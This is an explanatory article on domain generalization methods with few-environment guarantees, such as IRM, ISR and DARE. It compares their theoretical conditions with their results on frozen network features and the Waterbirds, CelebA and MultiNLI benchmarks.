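# How domain generalization methods with few-environment guarantees perform on pretrained features and standard benchmarks

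## What do few-environment guarantees promise, and under what conditions?

Domain generalization is the area of machine learning concerned with training models to work on data from sources absent from training. For example, a diagnostic model trained on scans from three hospitals may be used at a fourth. Several methods have mathematical proofs that, if the data meet certain assumptions, a small number of sources is enough to find a classifier that ignores misleading features. The number needed depends heavily on the assumptions.

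The Waterbirds dataset is a common illustration of the problem. It combines photographs of birds with photographs of places, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training set appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so the background predicts the label. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) report in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* that only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. They trained a ResNet-50 (a widely used image network) in the ordinary way, and it classified 86.7% of the test images correctly on average, but only 62.9% for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Researchers call each combination of label and misleading attribute a group, and the accuracy on the worst group is called worst-group accuracy.

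Ordinary training here means empirical risk minimization (ERM), which pools all the training data and minimizes the average error. ERM does not favour the bird over the background when both lower the error. The bird's shape is an invariant feature because its relation to the label is the same wherever the photograph comes from. The background is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in training but whose relation to the label changes between data sources.

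The methods with guarantees use information that ERM discards about which source, called an environment or domain, each example came from. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cow photographs from two countries. In one country, 80% of the cows stand in green pastures, and in the other, 90% do. This difference is evidence that the link between cows and grass is not stable, and shuffling the two sets together destroys that evidence.

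### Invariant Risk Minimization

A small numerical example from the same paper makes "stable" precise. X₁ is Gaussian noise with variance σ², Y equals X₁ plus independent noise of variance σ², and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The task is to predict Y, and the two training environments differ only in σ², which is 10 in the first and 20 in the second. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Regressing Y on both variables gives X₂ a coefficient of σ²/(σ²+1), about 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, and leaves less than 0.1 for X₁. ERM would therefore put nearly all its weight on X₂. This predicts Y better in training than using X₁ alone, but if a new environment changes how X₂ is generated while Y still depends on X₁ in the same way, the error can be arbitrarily large.

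Arjovsky and colleagues turned the idea into a training objective, Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM). A predictor has two parts, a featurizer Φ that maps the input to features and a classifier w on top of it. IRM asks for the pair with the lowest total training error, on the condition that one and the same w is optimal in every training environment:

minimize Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w ∈ argmin_v R^e(v∘Φ) for every training environment e,

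where R^e is the expected error in environment e. In the example X₁ alone meets the condition, while X₂ does not, either alone or together with X₁.

The IRM objective is hard to optimize because it is non-convex and each constraint is itself an optimization problem. The usual practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraints with a penalty. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath et al., 2021) showed that the linear form used in practice can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems, and can then do worse than ERM on new environments.

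### The linear Gaussian model

A proof about the number of environments needs a model of how environments can differ. Most of the results use one from Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. An example in environment e arises as follows:

- The label y is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise.
- The invariant features z_c follow a Gaussian distribution with mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c² in each of d_c dimensions. These parameters are the same in every environment.
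- The spurious features z_e follow a Gaussian distribution with mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e² in each of d_s dimensions. Both μ_e and σ_e depend on the environment.
- The observed input is x = A·z_c + B·z_e, a linear mix that is invertible and the same everywhere.

The learner has x, y and the environment's index, but not z_c or z_e.

In this model, the log-odds of the label given z_c are linear in z_c, with weights 2μ_c/σ_c² and intercept log(η/(1−η)). The optimal invariant predictor applies these weights to z_c and gives z_e no weight. Its accuracy is the same in every environment, whatever the values of μ_e and σ_e, and no other predictor has a lower worst-case error.

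The guarantees cover recovery of the optimal invariant predictor, not higher accuracy on data resembling the training set. On such data, this predictor can be much less accurate because it ignores spurious features, which are informative in the training environments. In a simulation by Rosenfeld and colleagues, the invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy, while the spurious ones allowed 99.8% on data resembling the training set.

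The proofs in this model also assume unlimited data in each environment, so every mean and covariance is known exactly. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) describes IRM as underspecified in two ways in practice, because the learner has only some of the possible environments and only finitely many examples from each. The assumption removes the second problem but not the first. This is generous to IRM, which Kamath and colleagues found "extremely fragile to sampling".

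### How many environments each method needs

Environment complexity is the number of training environments a method needs before it provably finds the optimal invariant predictor. One environment is never enough, because it can't show which relations are stable across environments. Two may also be too few. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives an example with two input variables in which the first variable alone and the pair together both look invariant across two environments, but a third environment rules out the pair.

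In a linear Gaussian example of this ambiguity, two spurious features each have variance 1, and their means for y = +1 are (3, 1) in one training environment and (1, 3) in the other. The best weight on each feature differs between the environments, but the sum of the features has mean 4 and variance 2 in both, so the best weight on the sum (twice the mean divided by the variance) is 4 in both. A classifier that adds this sum to the invariant features therefore satisfies IRM's constraint, and it has a lower training error than the optimal invariant predictor because it uses more information. In a new environment with means (−2, −2), however, the sum points to the wrong label. A third training environment with means (1, 1) would rule out this classifier, because the best weight on the sum there is 2.

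Rosenfeld and colleagues proved the general case. Such a misleading combination has to satisfy one equation per environment, and its d_s free coefficients can satisfy up to d_s equations. With at most d_s environments and linearly independent means, one always exists and scores better on IRM's objective. With d_s+1 environments, none exists if the environments differ enough. In the example, a third environment with means (2, 2) would not have helped, because its means lie halfway between those of the other two and the best weight on the sum is still 4. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring that no mean be an affine combination of the others (a weighted sum whose weights sum to 1), and it puts a similar condition on the variances.

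Their simulation, with six spurious dimensions, agreed with the theorem. With six or fewer environments, IRM performed about as well as ERM and failed badly when the spurious correlations reversed at test time. With more than six, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor, and it occasionally did so with exactly six. However, the optimization was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the researchers tuned it carefully.

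Later methods needed fewer environments, mostly because they used more of the data's statistics and assumed more about them. Wang and colleagues introduced Invariant-feature Subspace Recovery (ISR), a family of methods that find and remove the directions in which features vary across environments. ISR-Mean uses each environment's means, and ISR-Cov uses the covariances. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) added ISR-Multiclass, for problems with k classes. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that discards spurious directions in rounds. *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2022) proposed DARE, which rescales each environment's features to a common form before fitting one linear predictor.

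| Method | Environments needed | With d_s = 100 | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | d_s + 1 | 101 | No environment's spurious mean is an affine combination of the others; a further condition on the variances; the optimizer reaches the global optimum |
| ISR-Mean | d_s + 1 | 101 | No environment's spurious mean is an affine combination of the others |
| ISR-Multiclass | ⌈d_s/k⌉ + 1 | 11 if k = 10 | Spurious means vary independently across classes and environments |
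| Iterative feature matching | Order of log d_s, up to further logarithmic factors | No explicit number | Spurious covariances contain a random component in each environment |
| ISR-Cov | 2 | 2 | The variance of the spurious features differs between the two environments |
| DARE | Rank of the variation in environment means | 100 if the means vary in 100 directions | Environments are linear distortions of shared hidden features |

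ISR-Mean's guarantee requires the same number of environments as IRM's but no condition on the variances. ISR-Mean also reliably reaches its optimum, because it consists of standard linear algebra followed by a convex fit. The theorem for IRM assumes that its non-convex problem has already been solved.

ISR-Multiclass can need fewer environments because each class can have its own spurious mean in each environment. With k classes, E environments give (E−1)·k differences between means, and the argument requires d_s of these differences to be linearly independent. This is slightly stronger than the paper's formal condition, which concerns the span of the means themselves. In the original model, having two classes does not halve the number of environments needed, because one class's mean is the mirror image of the other's and adds no new direction.

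ISR-Cov needs only two environments, the fewest possible. It subtracts one environment's covariance matrix from the other's, which cancels the invariant part and leaves all the spurious directions at once. This works because, in the model, all spurious features in an environment share one variance. If a spurious direction had the same variance in both environments, it would cancel too, and the method would mistake it for an invariant one. If the two variances are close, noise in a finite sample can hide the difference, so Wang and colleagues used a version that combines many pairs of environments in their experiments.

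Iterative feature matching replaces the shared variance with a more general assumption, that the spurious covariance in each environment can be almost anything of bounded size, plus a random perturbation. Each round takes a fresh subset of environments and keeps the largest set of directions whose covariance, given the label, agrees across that subset. This keeps the invariant directions and removes a constant fraction of the spurious ones, which rarely agree, so the number of rounds grows only with log d_s. The guarantee holds with high probability. Chen and colleagues also proved that, even with the random perturbation, ERM can do worse than chance on the test environments and spurious features can satisfy IRM's constraint when there are d_s environments or fewer. They mention a simpler algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments under their assumption, but call it "extremely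 brittle" and dependent on the exact data model. Wang and colleagues note its similarity to ISR-Cov.

The number of environments DARE requires is not strictly comparable with the numbers for the other methods, because DARE uses a different model of the data. In this model, the label depends on hidden features in the same way in every environment, but each environment shifts these features and distorts them by its own linear map. DARE needs as many environments as there are independent directions in which the environment means move. If they move in all d_s spurious directions, DARE needs d_s environments, one fewer than IRM.

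DARE also has an error bound that can hold with fewer environments than its threshold, where the theorems for IRM and ISR give no guarantee. The bound applies once the number of environments E reaches the effective rank of the variation, which is the total variance over all directions divided by the largest variance in any one direction. With high probability, the excess error over the best worst-case predictor then shrinks roughly as 1/√E. If one direction carries most of the variation, the effective rank is close to 1 even when the ordinary rank is in the hundreds. The bound becomes loose when two directions vary by nearly equal amounts, and the theorem covers the regression form of DARE, not the classification form.

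Every count in the table depends on a linear relation between the hidden features and the input. For non-linear relations, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that nearly satisfies IRM's penalized objective and matches the optimal invariant predictor on almost all the training data. But in an environment whose spurious mean is far enough from those in training, the same predictor behaves like ERM on almost every example. The pixels of a photograph are not a linear mix of bird and background, so researchers instead apply the linear methods to frozen features, the outputs of a trained network's last hidden layer. They keep these features fixed while training a new linear classifier on them. Whether such features meet the conditions in the table has to be tested empirically.

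### The two kinds of benchmark

Experiments with these methods use two kinds of benchmark. Subpopulation-shift benchmarks (Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI) test whether a classifier still works when the training groups appear in different proportions. Unseen-domain benchmarks (PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and DomainNet) test whether a classifier trained on several environments works on a new one.

In the subpopulation benchmarks, a spurious feature can accurately predict the labels of the majority. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) explains that the classifier then fails on minority groups in which the correlation is reversed. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious attribute; of 162,000 training images, 1,387 show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or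 does neither, and negation words such as "never" are correlated with contradiction in the training data. Wang and colleagues treat each value of the spurious attribute as an environment, which gives two environments in each of the three datasets.

The benchmarks with unseen domains have a few more environments. PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and an experimenter trains on three of these domains and tests on the fourth. VLCS and Office-Home also have four domains, and DomainNet has six. With three training environments, a guarantee that needs d_s+1 environments for d_s spurious dimensions covers at most two such dimensions. ISR-Multiclass could in principle cover 130 on Office-Home, which has 65 classes. For comparison, the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features.

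## How is a method proved for linear data applied to a trained network?

Invariant-feature Subspace Recovery (ISR) needs a feature vector, a label and an environment index for each training example. On real data, the feature vectors are a trained network's frozen features, and ISR's classifier replaces the network's final layer. The core of the algorithm stays the same, but several steps around it change, and the theorems do not cover all of the changes.

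### ISR-Mean

ISR-Mean has four steps:

1. Choose one class and average its feature vectors separately in each environment.
2. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to these averages. PCA finds a set of perpendicular directions and measures how much the averages vary along each.
3. Drop the directions along which the averages vary.
4. Fit a linear classifier by ERM to the training data from all classes, using only the remaining directions.

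In the linear Gaussian model, the average feature vector for the class y = +1 in environment e is A·μ_c + B·μ_e. The first term is the same in every environment, so subtracting one environment's average from another's leaves only the spurious part, B·(μ_e − μ_e′). With enough environments, these differences cover every spurious direction, so projecting the features onto the directions perpendicular to all of them leaves a representation that depends only on the invariant features.

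Step 1 uses a single class because the two classes have opposite means. If both classes are equally common, the average over all examples is zero in every environment, so PCA finds no variation in the averages across environments.

A small example with one invariant feature and two spurious ones shows how the method works and how it fails. For y = +1, the invariant feature has mean 1, and the spurious features have means (3, 0) in the first environment and (1, 2) in the second. For simplicity, the learner observes the three features directly, each feature has variance 1, and the classes are equally common.

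The class averages are then (1, 3, 0) and (1, 1, 2). They differ by (0, 2, −2), so ISR-Mean detects and drops only the spurious direction (1, −1). Along the spurious direction (1, 1), both environments have the same mean, 3/√2 or about 2.12, so this direction looks as invariant as the invariant feature. The table adds a third environment, with spurious means (−2, −1), where the mean along (1, 1) changes sign.

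| Direction | Mean in environment 1 | Mean in environment 2 | Mean in environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spurious, (1, −1) | 2.12 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Spurious, (1, 1) | 2.12 | 2.12 | −2.12 |

After training on the first two environments, the classifier has a weight of 2 on the invariant feature and about 4.24 on the direction (1, 1). Each weight is twice the mean divided by the variance. The classifier is right 99.0% of the time in the training environments but only 6.8% of the time in the third. The optimal invariant predictor would be right 84.1% of the time in all three.

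Adding the third environment to the training set fixes the problem. The averages now vary along both spurious directions. PCA gives variances of 4.62 and 1.15 in the spurious plane and zero along the invariant feature, so ISR-Mean keeps only the invariant feature and recovers the optimal invariant predictor. This matches the theorem, which requires three environments for two spurious dimensions.

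The method works the same way when the learner observes only mixtures. Suppose the first input is the sum of the invariant feature and the first spurious feature, and the other two inputs are the spurious features themselves. None of the three inputs is invariant. The class averages become (4, 3, 0), (2, 1, 2) and (−1, −2, −1), and the only direction along which they do not vary is (1, −1, 0). This direction corresponds to the first input minus the second, which equals the invariant feature.

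In step 3, the 2022 version of ISR-Mean kept as many low-variance directions as there are invariant features. This can fail when there are too few environments. In the example with two environments, a whole plane has zero variance, and the method would keep only one direction from it. PCA gives no reason to prefer one over another, so the method could keep (1, 1) and lose the invariant feature. In 2023, Wang and colleagues recommended removing only the directions that clearly vary. This always keeps the invariant feature, but it also keeps any spurious direction that doesn't clearly vary across the environments. With E environments, ISR-Mean can identify at most E − 1 directions to remove.

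### ISR-Cov

ISR-Cov replaces the averages with the difference between two environments' covariance matrices for one class. In the model, this difference equals (σ₁² − σ₂²)·BBᵀ, where σ₁² and σ₂² are the spurious variances in the two environments. ISR-Cov computes the eigenvectors of the difference, keeps those with eigenvalue zero, along which the variance did not change, and drops the rest. The last step is the same as in ISR-Mean.

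In the example, suppose the spurious variance is 4 in the first environment and 1 in the second, while the invariant variance is 1 in both. The covariance matrices are diagonal, with entries (1, 4, 4) and (1, 1, 1). Their difference has diagonal entries (0, 3, 3), so ISR-Cov finds both spurious directions from two environments, including the direction (1, 1) that ISR-Mean missed.

One version of Wang and colleagues' method estimates the invariant subspace once for each pair of environments and combines the estimates with a flag mean, a kind of average for subspaces. Ten environments give up to 45 pairs, but two environments give only one pair, so there is only one estimate and nothing to average.

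### A check on synthetic data

In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) proposed six small problems for testing methods of this kind. In the standard setting, each problem has five invariant and five spurious dimensions and 10,000 examples per environment. In the test data, they shuffled the spurious features at random across examples, so a classifier that relies on them loses accuracy. They also trained an "oracle" on shuffled data to show the lowest error a method could reach.

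Wang and colleagues ran ISR on the four classification problems, with 2 to 10 environments and 50 random seeds. The problems are Example 2, Example 3, and a "scrambled" version of each, in which a random rotation mixes the invariant and spurious features.

Example 3 closely resembles the linear Gaussian model. The invariant features have the same small mean in every environment, while the spurious features have larger means that vary across environments. With three environments, Aubin and colleagues found that ERM and IRMv1 both misclassified 47% to 49% of the test examples, which is hardly better than guessing, while the oracle's error was close to zero. IRMv1 approached the optimum with about six environments, which is d_s + 1.

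ISR-Mean matched the oracle once it had more than five environments, as its theorem predicts. Wang and colleagues report that IRMv1 needed more environments to match the oracle fully. Example 3 isn't a proper test of ISR-Cov because the spurious variance is the same in every environment, so they created a variant in which it differs. On this variant, ISR-Cov matched the oracle with two or more environments, and the other methods did about as well as on the original. Scrambling did not change these findings.

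Example 2 imitates the problem of telling cows from camels. The invariant features represent the animal and the spurious features represent the background, which matches the animal in 95% to 99% of the examples in the first three environments. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, the animal features are a fiftieth the scale of the background features, so a classifier needs very large weights to use them. With three environments, ERM's error was 40% to 47% and IRMv1's was 42% to 50%.

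Both ISR methods matched the oracle's error on Example 2 with only a few environments. ISR-Mean generally needs six environments for five spurious dimensions, but fewer are enough here because the five background features all move together. The class averages change between environments only with how often the animal appears against its usual background, so they move along a single direction. Both classes have a mean of zero along the other four spurious directions, so keeping those directions does no harm. The number of directions in which the averages move can therefore matter more than the number of spurious features.

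Wang and colleagues later tested ISR-Multiclass on a version of Example 3 with two to seven classes. This method runs PCA separately for each class and pools the directions it finds. It needed about three environments with three classes and two with more than five classes, which again roughly agreed with the theorem.

These results confirm that the methods can work with finite data when the assumptions hold. But the conditions were favourable, since each environment had 10,000 examples for only ten dimensions and the researchers knew how many dimensions were spurious.

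### What changes on a trained network

For the experiments on real data, Wang and colleagues first trained ResNet-50 networks on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI. They used ERM and two methods that require group labels during training, reweighting, which gives rare groups more weight, and GroupDRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst group. In every case they kept the network from the epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. They then froze the network and ran ISR on its features for the training set. In their conference slides, they describe this use of ISR as post-processing for trained models.

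On Waterbirds, for example, if the chosen class is waterbirds, ISR-Mean separately averages the features of waterbirds on water and those of waterbirds on land. The difference between the two averages is the only direction it treats as spurious.

The estimates are much less reliable here than in the synthetic tests. The training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, so that group's estimated covariance matrix has rank at most 55 in a 2,048-dimensional feature space, whatever the true covariance is.

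Wang and colleagues made four changes to cope with real features.

**They compressed the features before running ISR.** They used PCA for this too, reasoning that the training features lie approximately in a smaller subspace. If the features lay exactly in that subspace, compression would lose nothing and the theorems would still apply. Otherwise, compression removes the directions with the least variance, and the theorems don't guarantee that these are unimportant. In Example 2, compressing the ten dimensions to five would remove all the invariant features, because they vary much less than the background.

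**Wang and colleagues shrank the spurious directions instead of removing them**, because removing them had caused numerical instability. They call the new procedure equivalent to the original algorithm, but this is strictly true only if the directions shrink to zero. If a spurious direction shrinks to a tenth of its former size, a new classifier can compensate with a weight ten times as large, so shrinking does not change the best classifier's predictions unless training penalizes large weights. With the common penalty on squared weights, the penalty for the same reliance on the spurious direction becomes 100 times as large. The outcome then depends on the amount of shrinkage and the strength of the penalty, neither of which the theorems cover.

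**The number of spurious dimensions, d_s, was set by hand.** For ISR-Mean it was set to 1, because with two environments the method can find at most one spurious direction. The guarantee therefore applies only if the network's features have a single spurious dimension. If they have more, ISR-Mean can fail as it did in the example with two environments.

The ISR-Cov experiments treated d_s, the number of spurious dimensions, as a hyperparameter to tune. With unlimited data, tuning would be unnecessary because only the invariant directions would have eigenvalues of exactly zero. With finite data, noise makes all the eigenvalues nonzero, so separating the invariant directions from the spurious ones requires a cutoff, which the theorem does not provide. A value of d_s that gives good validation results may not equal the true number of spurious dimensions.

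**They sometimes adapted the network's original classifier instead of fitting a new one.** They report that this worked well in some cases. In an adapted classifier, shrinking a direction reduces its influence on the prediction because the weights don't change to compensate. But those weights were learned while the spurious features were still available, whereas the theorems assume that ERM fits a new classifier after the spurious directions are removed.

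The choice of class can also matter for a trained network. In the binary model, either class gives the same result because the two classes have mirror-image means and identical covariances, but a real network's features need not have this symmetry. In Wang, Si and colleagues' code for *Invariant-feature Subspace Recovery (ISR)*, the user sets both the class and the number of spurious features to remove.

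Wang and colleagues later applied a variant called ISR-Regression, which averages all the examples in an environment because regression has no classes to separate. To predict law students' undergraduate grades, they compressed a small network's 30 features to 10 and removed the spurious directions by scaling them to zero. To predict the rotation of coloured images of clothing, they used validation data to choose how many directions to shrink and by how much. Redness varied continuously with the angle in that dataset, so they had to create the environments by sorting images into bins by average redness.

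The theorems thus cover the central calculation, which finds the directions that vary, removes them and fits a new classifier to the rest. They apply only if the features follow the linear Gaussian model.

### Why iterative feature matching was not carried over

Chen and colleagues tested the iterative feature matching algorithm itself only on synthetic Gaussian data. Its assumption about the spurious covariances is more general than ISR-Cov's, so it might be a better candidate for trained networks.

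That experiment had 3 invariant and 32 spurious dimensions, 1,000 examples per environment and between 3 and 15 environments. ERM and IRM did poorly. Iterative feature matching achieved the highest test accuracy for a given number of environments. It outperformed CORAL, an older method that trains the features and classifier together while penalizing differences between environments in the features' means and covariances.

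The other experiment used Noised MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with an extra row of 28 noise pixels in each image. Chen and colleagues divided the 60,000 images into 12 groups and split each group into a training and a test environment. In training, the average noise pattern depended on the digit, so a classifier could use the noise to predict the label. The covariance of the noise differed between environments. In the test data, the noise was unrelated to the digit.

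For this dataset, Chen and colleagues trained neural networks with one to six layers and did not use iterative feature matching. That algorithm matches features across environments before it fits a classifier, and they say that with neural networks this unsupervised stage "would fail to extract features informative of the label". This is plausibly because a flexible network can satisfy the matching condition with features that agree across environments but contain little information about the digit. The linear algorithm avoids this problem because it keeps as many directions as possible.

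Instead, they tested whether CORAL would improve by matching features at several stages, as the algorithm does. In a network with three layers of decreasing width, ERM reached 56.0% accuracy and IRM 56.1%. Standard CORAL, which matches features only at the last layer, reached 65.2%. Matching at every layer raised this to 77.9%, or 75.5% when each layer used a different set of environments, as in the theory. When all three layers had the same width, the gain over standard CORAL was only about 3 percentage points.

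This is encouraging for feature matching in general but weak evidence about the guarantee. The theorem does not cover networks that learn their features and classifier together. Chen and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its accuracy on the test environments, which is not possible in a real application.

The linear algorithm could in principle run on frozen features, as ISR does, but the common benchmarks have too few environments for it. The proof uses three new environments in the last round alone, while the subpopulation benchmarks have two in total and PACS has three for training.

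Chen and colleagues call the simpler alternative "extremely brittle" but did not test it. ISR-Cov relies on the same subtraction of covariance matrices, so their objection applies to it too. Tuning d_s or combining several pairs of environments only partly addresses the objection.

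## How much do these methods help against spurious correlations?

When Wang and colleagues applied ISR to networks trained by ERM, worst-group accuracy rose by 7 to 33 percentage points on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. It changed much less when they applied ISR to networks trained with GroupDRO. On all three datasets, GroupDRO alone also outperformed ISR applied to an ERM network, although both methods use environment labels.

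### The three datasets

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues set up all three tests in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They built Waterbirds and divided the existing datasets CelebA and MultiNLI into groups.

| Dataset | Label | Environment | Groups | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4 | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land (1.2%) |
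| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Female or male | 4 | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men (0.9%) |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | Negation word or none | 6 | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation word (0.7%) |

(Wang and colleagues give the size of the MultiNLI training set as 20,000, which seems to be a slip.)

In the Waterbirds training set, Sagawa and colleagues placed 95% of each type of bird on its matching background. The set has 56 waterbirds on land and about 180 landbirds on water, compared with about 3,500 landbirds on land and 1,060 waterbirds on water. They split each type evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, because otherwise the rare groups would be too small to estimate accuracy reliably. They acknowledge that a validation set in a real application would probably be as skewed as the training set, which would make tuning harder.

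Networks trained by ERM to convergence classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly in every group, including the rare ones. They did much worse on new examples from some of these groups, with worst-group test accuracy of only 60.0% on Waterbirds, 41.1% on CelebA and 65.7% on MultiNLI.

This is also a problem for GroupDRO. If a network already has almost no training loss in any group, minimizing the worst group's loss can barely change it. With ordinary settings, GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1%, the same as ERM's. GroupDRO's rose to 86.7% with a much stronger penalty on large weights, and to 88.3% when training stopped after one pass through the data. The same changes did not help ERM, which then did well on average but lost accuracy on the rare groups. GroupDRO is therefore a strong baseline only when something prevents the network from fitting the training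 data perfectly.

### ISR on trained networks

Wang and colleagues used Sagawa and colleagues' code and settings, and repeated each training run with 10 random seeds. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over the seeds, before and after ISR.

| Dataset | Training method | Original network | With ISR-Mean | With ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 62.9 | 76.1 | 82.5 |
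| Waterbirds | Reweighting | 87.7 | 88.0 | 88.7 |
| Waterbirds | GroupDRO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| CelebA | ERM | 46.4 | 55.4 | 79.7 |
| CelebA | Reweighting | 84.4 | 90.1 | 88.8 |
| CelebA | GroupDRO | 88.2 | 91.0 | 90.4 |
| MultiNLI | ERM | 66.0 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| MultiNLI | Reweighting | 64.7 | 67.9 | 66.3 |
| MultiNLI | GroupDRO | 78.4 | 79.0 | 78.9 |

The gains on ERM networks are large, especially for a method that leaves the rest of the network unchanged. They show that these networks had learned features useful for the rare groups, even though the original last layer used them poorly. The CelebA results varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of about 6 points for ISR-Mean and 5 for ISR-Cov.

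ISR-Cov did better than ISR-Mean on all three sets of ERM networks, by 6 points on Waterbirds, 24 on CelebA and 2 on MultiNLI. With two environments, ISR-Mean can find at most one spurious dimension. If the features had followed the linear Gaussian model with only one such dimension, ISR-Mean would have found the optimal invariant predictor, and ISR-Cov could not have done better in the worst environment. The difference on CelebA therefore suggests that its spurious information occupied more than one direction. Another possible reason for the difference is that Wang and colleagues tuned the number of directions only for ISR-Cov.

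Applying ISR-Cov to ERM networks raised average accuracy from 86.7% to 90.5% on Waterbirds but lowered it from 95.1% to 90.1% on CelebA. This is probably because the groups that are rare in training are common in the Waterbirds test set but not in CelebA's. Half of the test waterbirds are on land, so doing better on them raises the average if every test image counts equally. In CelebA, blond men are rare in the test set too, and a classifier that stops using gender loses accuracy on the much larger groups for which gender was a good clue. Wang and colleagues write that average accuracy stayed about the same, which is true of most of their results but not of this one.

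GroupDRO without ISR reached 90.8%, 88.2% and 78.4% on the three datasets. The best result for ISR applied to an ERM network was about 8 points lower on Waterbirds and CelebA and 4 points lower on MultiNLI. ISR-Cov thus achieved between two-thirds and four-fifths of GroupDRO's improvement over ERM. Reweighting, a much simpler method, also did better than ISR applied to an ERM network on Waterbirds and CelebA, but not on MultiNLI.

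Adding ISR to GroupDRO made little difference on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, changing worst-group accuracy by −0.4 to +0.5 points, less than the standard deviation between seeds. The one decrease, for ISR-Mean on Waterbirds, contradicts the paper's statement that ISR improved worst-group accuracy in every case. On CelebA, however, ISR improved GroupDRO by 2 to 3 points and reweighting by 4 to 6. ISR-Mean also reduced GroupDRO's standard deviation between seeds on CelebA from 1.7 to 0.3 points.

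ISR takes less compute than GroupDRO because it needs only an eigendecomposition and a linear fit on an already trained network, while GroupDRO trains the whole network with environment labels. But the table doesn't show how much of ISR's gain comes from removing spurious directions, because it compares ISR only with the original last layer. The natural control is retraining the last layer on balanced data, which a later section covers.

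Wang and colleagues, who proposed ISR, produced all of these ISR results. Their worst-group accuracies for ERM are within about 5 points of those Sagawa and colleagues reported earlier, which gives the baselines some outside support. The ISR figures have no such check here, and one would be useful because the results may depend on choices the method leaves to the user.

### With only some of the environment labels

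The best practical argument for ISR comes from a Waterbirds test in which Wang and colleagues applied it to the same ERM networks as before but kept the environment labels for only a random part of the training set.

| Training images with an environment label | Method | Worst-group accuracy | Gain over the original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | ISR-Mean | 73.4% | 10.5 points |
| 100% | ISR-Mean | 76.1% | 13.2 points |
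| 50% | ISR-Cov | 80.9% | 18.0 points |
| 100% | ISR-Cov | 82.5% | 19.5 points |

ISR-Mean kept about four-fifths of its gain with a tenth of the labels, or about 480 labelled images, of which only five or six would show a waterbird on land. It can work with so few because it uses the labels only to estimate the difference between two averages. The final classifier needs no environment labels, so it can still learn from every training image. ISR-Cov has to estimate how the features vary together, which generally takes more data.

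However, the test understates how many labels are needed in practice. Wang and colleagues had selected the ERM networks by worst-group validation accuracy, which requires a background label for every validation image. The validation set contains about 1,200 images, more than twice as many as the 480 labelled training images. It also contains more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the whole training set. The experiment therefore shows only that ISR can work with few training labels.

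The test also compares ISR only with the original ERM network, not with GroupDRO or reweighting using the same partial labels. GroupDRO can tolerate labels that are imperfect in another way. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender labels with labels for whether the person was wearing lipstick, and added four distracting attributes such as glasses and smiling, making 64 groups. GroupDRO's accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when it had the gender labels and 37.8% for ERM.

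### More classes and continuous labels

In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested ISR-Multiclass and ISR-Regression on three more datasets. They again compared the results with those of an oracle.

- **Ten-class Coloured MNIST** consists of handwritten digits. Each digit usually has its own colour in training, but the colours are random in the test data. Each combination of digit and colour is a group, so there are 100 groups.
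- **Rotated Coloured Fashion-MNIST** consists of pictures of clothing, and the task is to predict the angle of rotation. In training, pictures with larger angles tend to be redder, while in the test data colour and angle are unrelated.
- **Law School** is a table of data about people taking the bar exam, and the task is to predict their undergraduate grades. The researchers resampled the training data so that high grades were more common for one gender.

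The table shows the results of applying ISR to networks trained by ERM. The last column is the improvement from ISR as a share of the difference between ERM and the oracle.

| Dataset and measure | ERM | ERM with ISR | Oracle | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, average accuracy | 58.2% | 78.5% | 99.0% | 50% |
| Fashion-MNIST, average error (lower is better) | 0.262 | 0.247 | 0.112 | 10% |
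| Fashion-MNIST, worst-group error (lower is better) | 0.291 | 0.270 | 0.164 | 17% |
| Law School, average R² | 0.224 | 0.239 | 0.321 | 15% |
| Law School, worst-group R² | 0.163 | 0.193 | 0.299 | 22% |

The error on Fashion-MNIST is the root mean squared error, and R² is the share of the variation in grades that the model explains.

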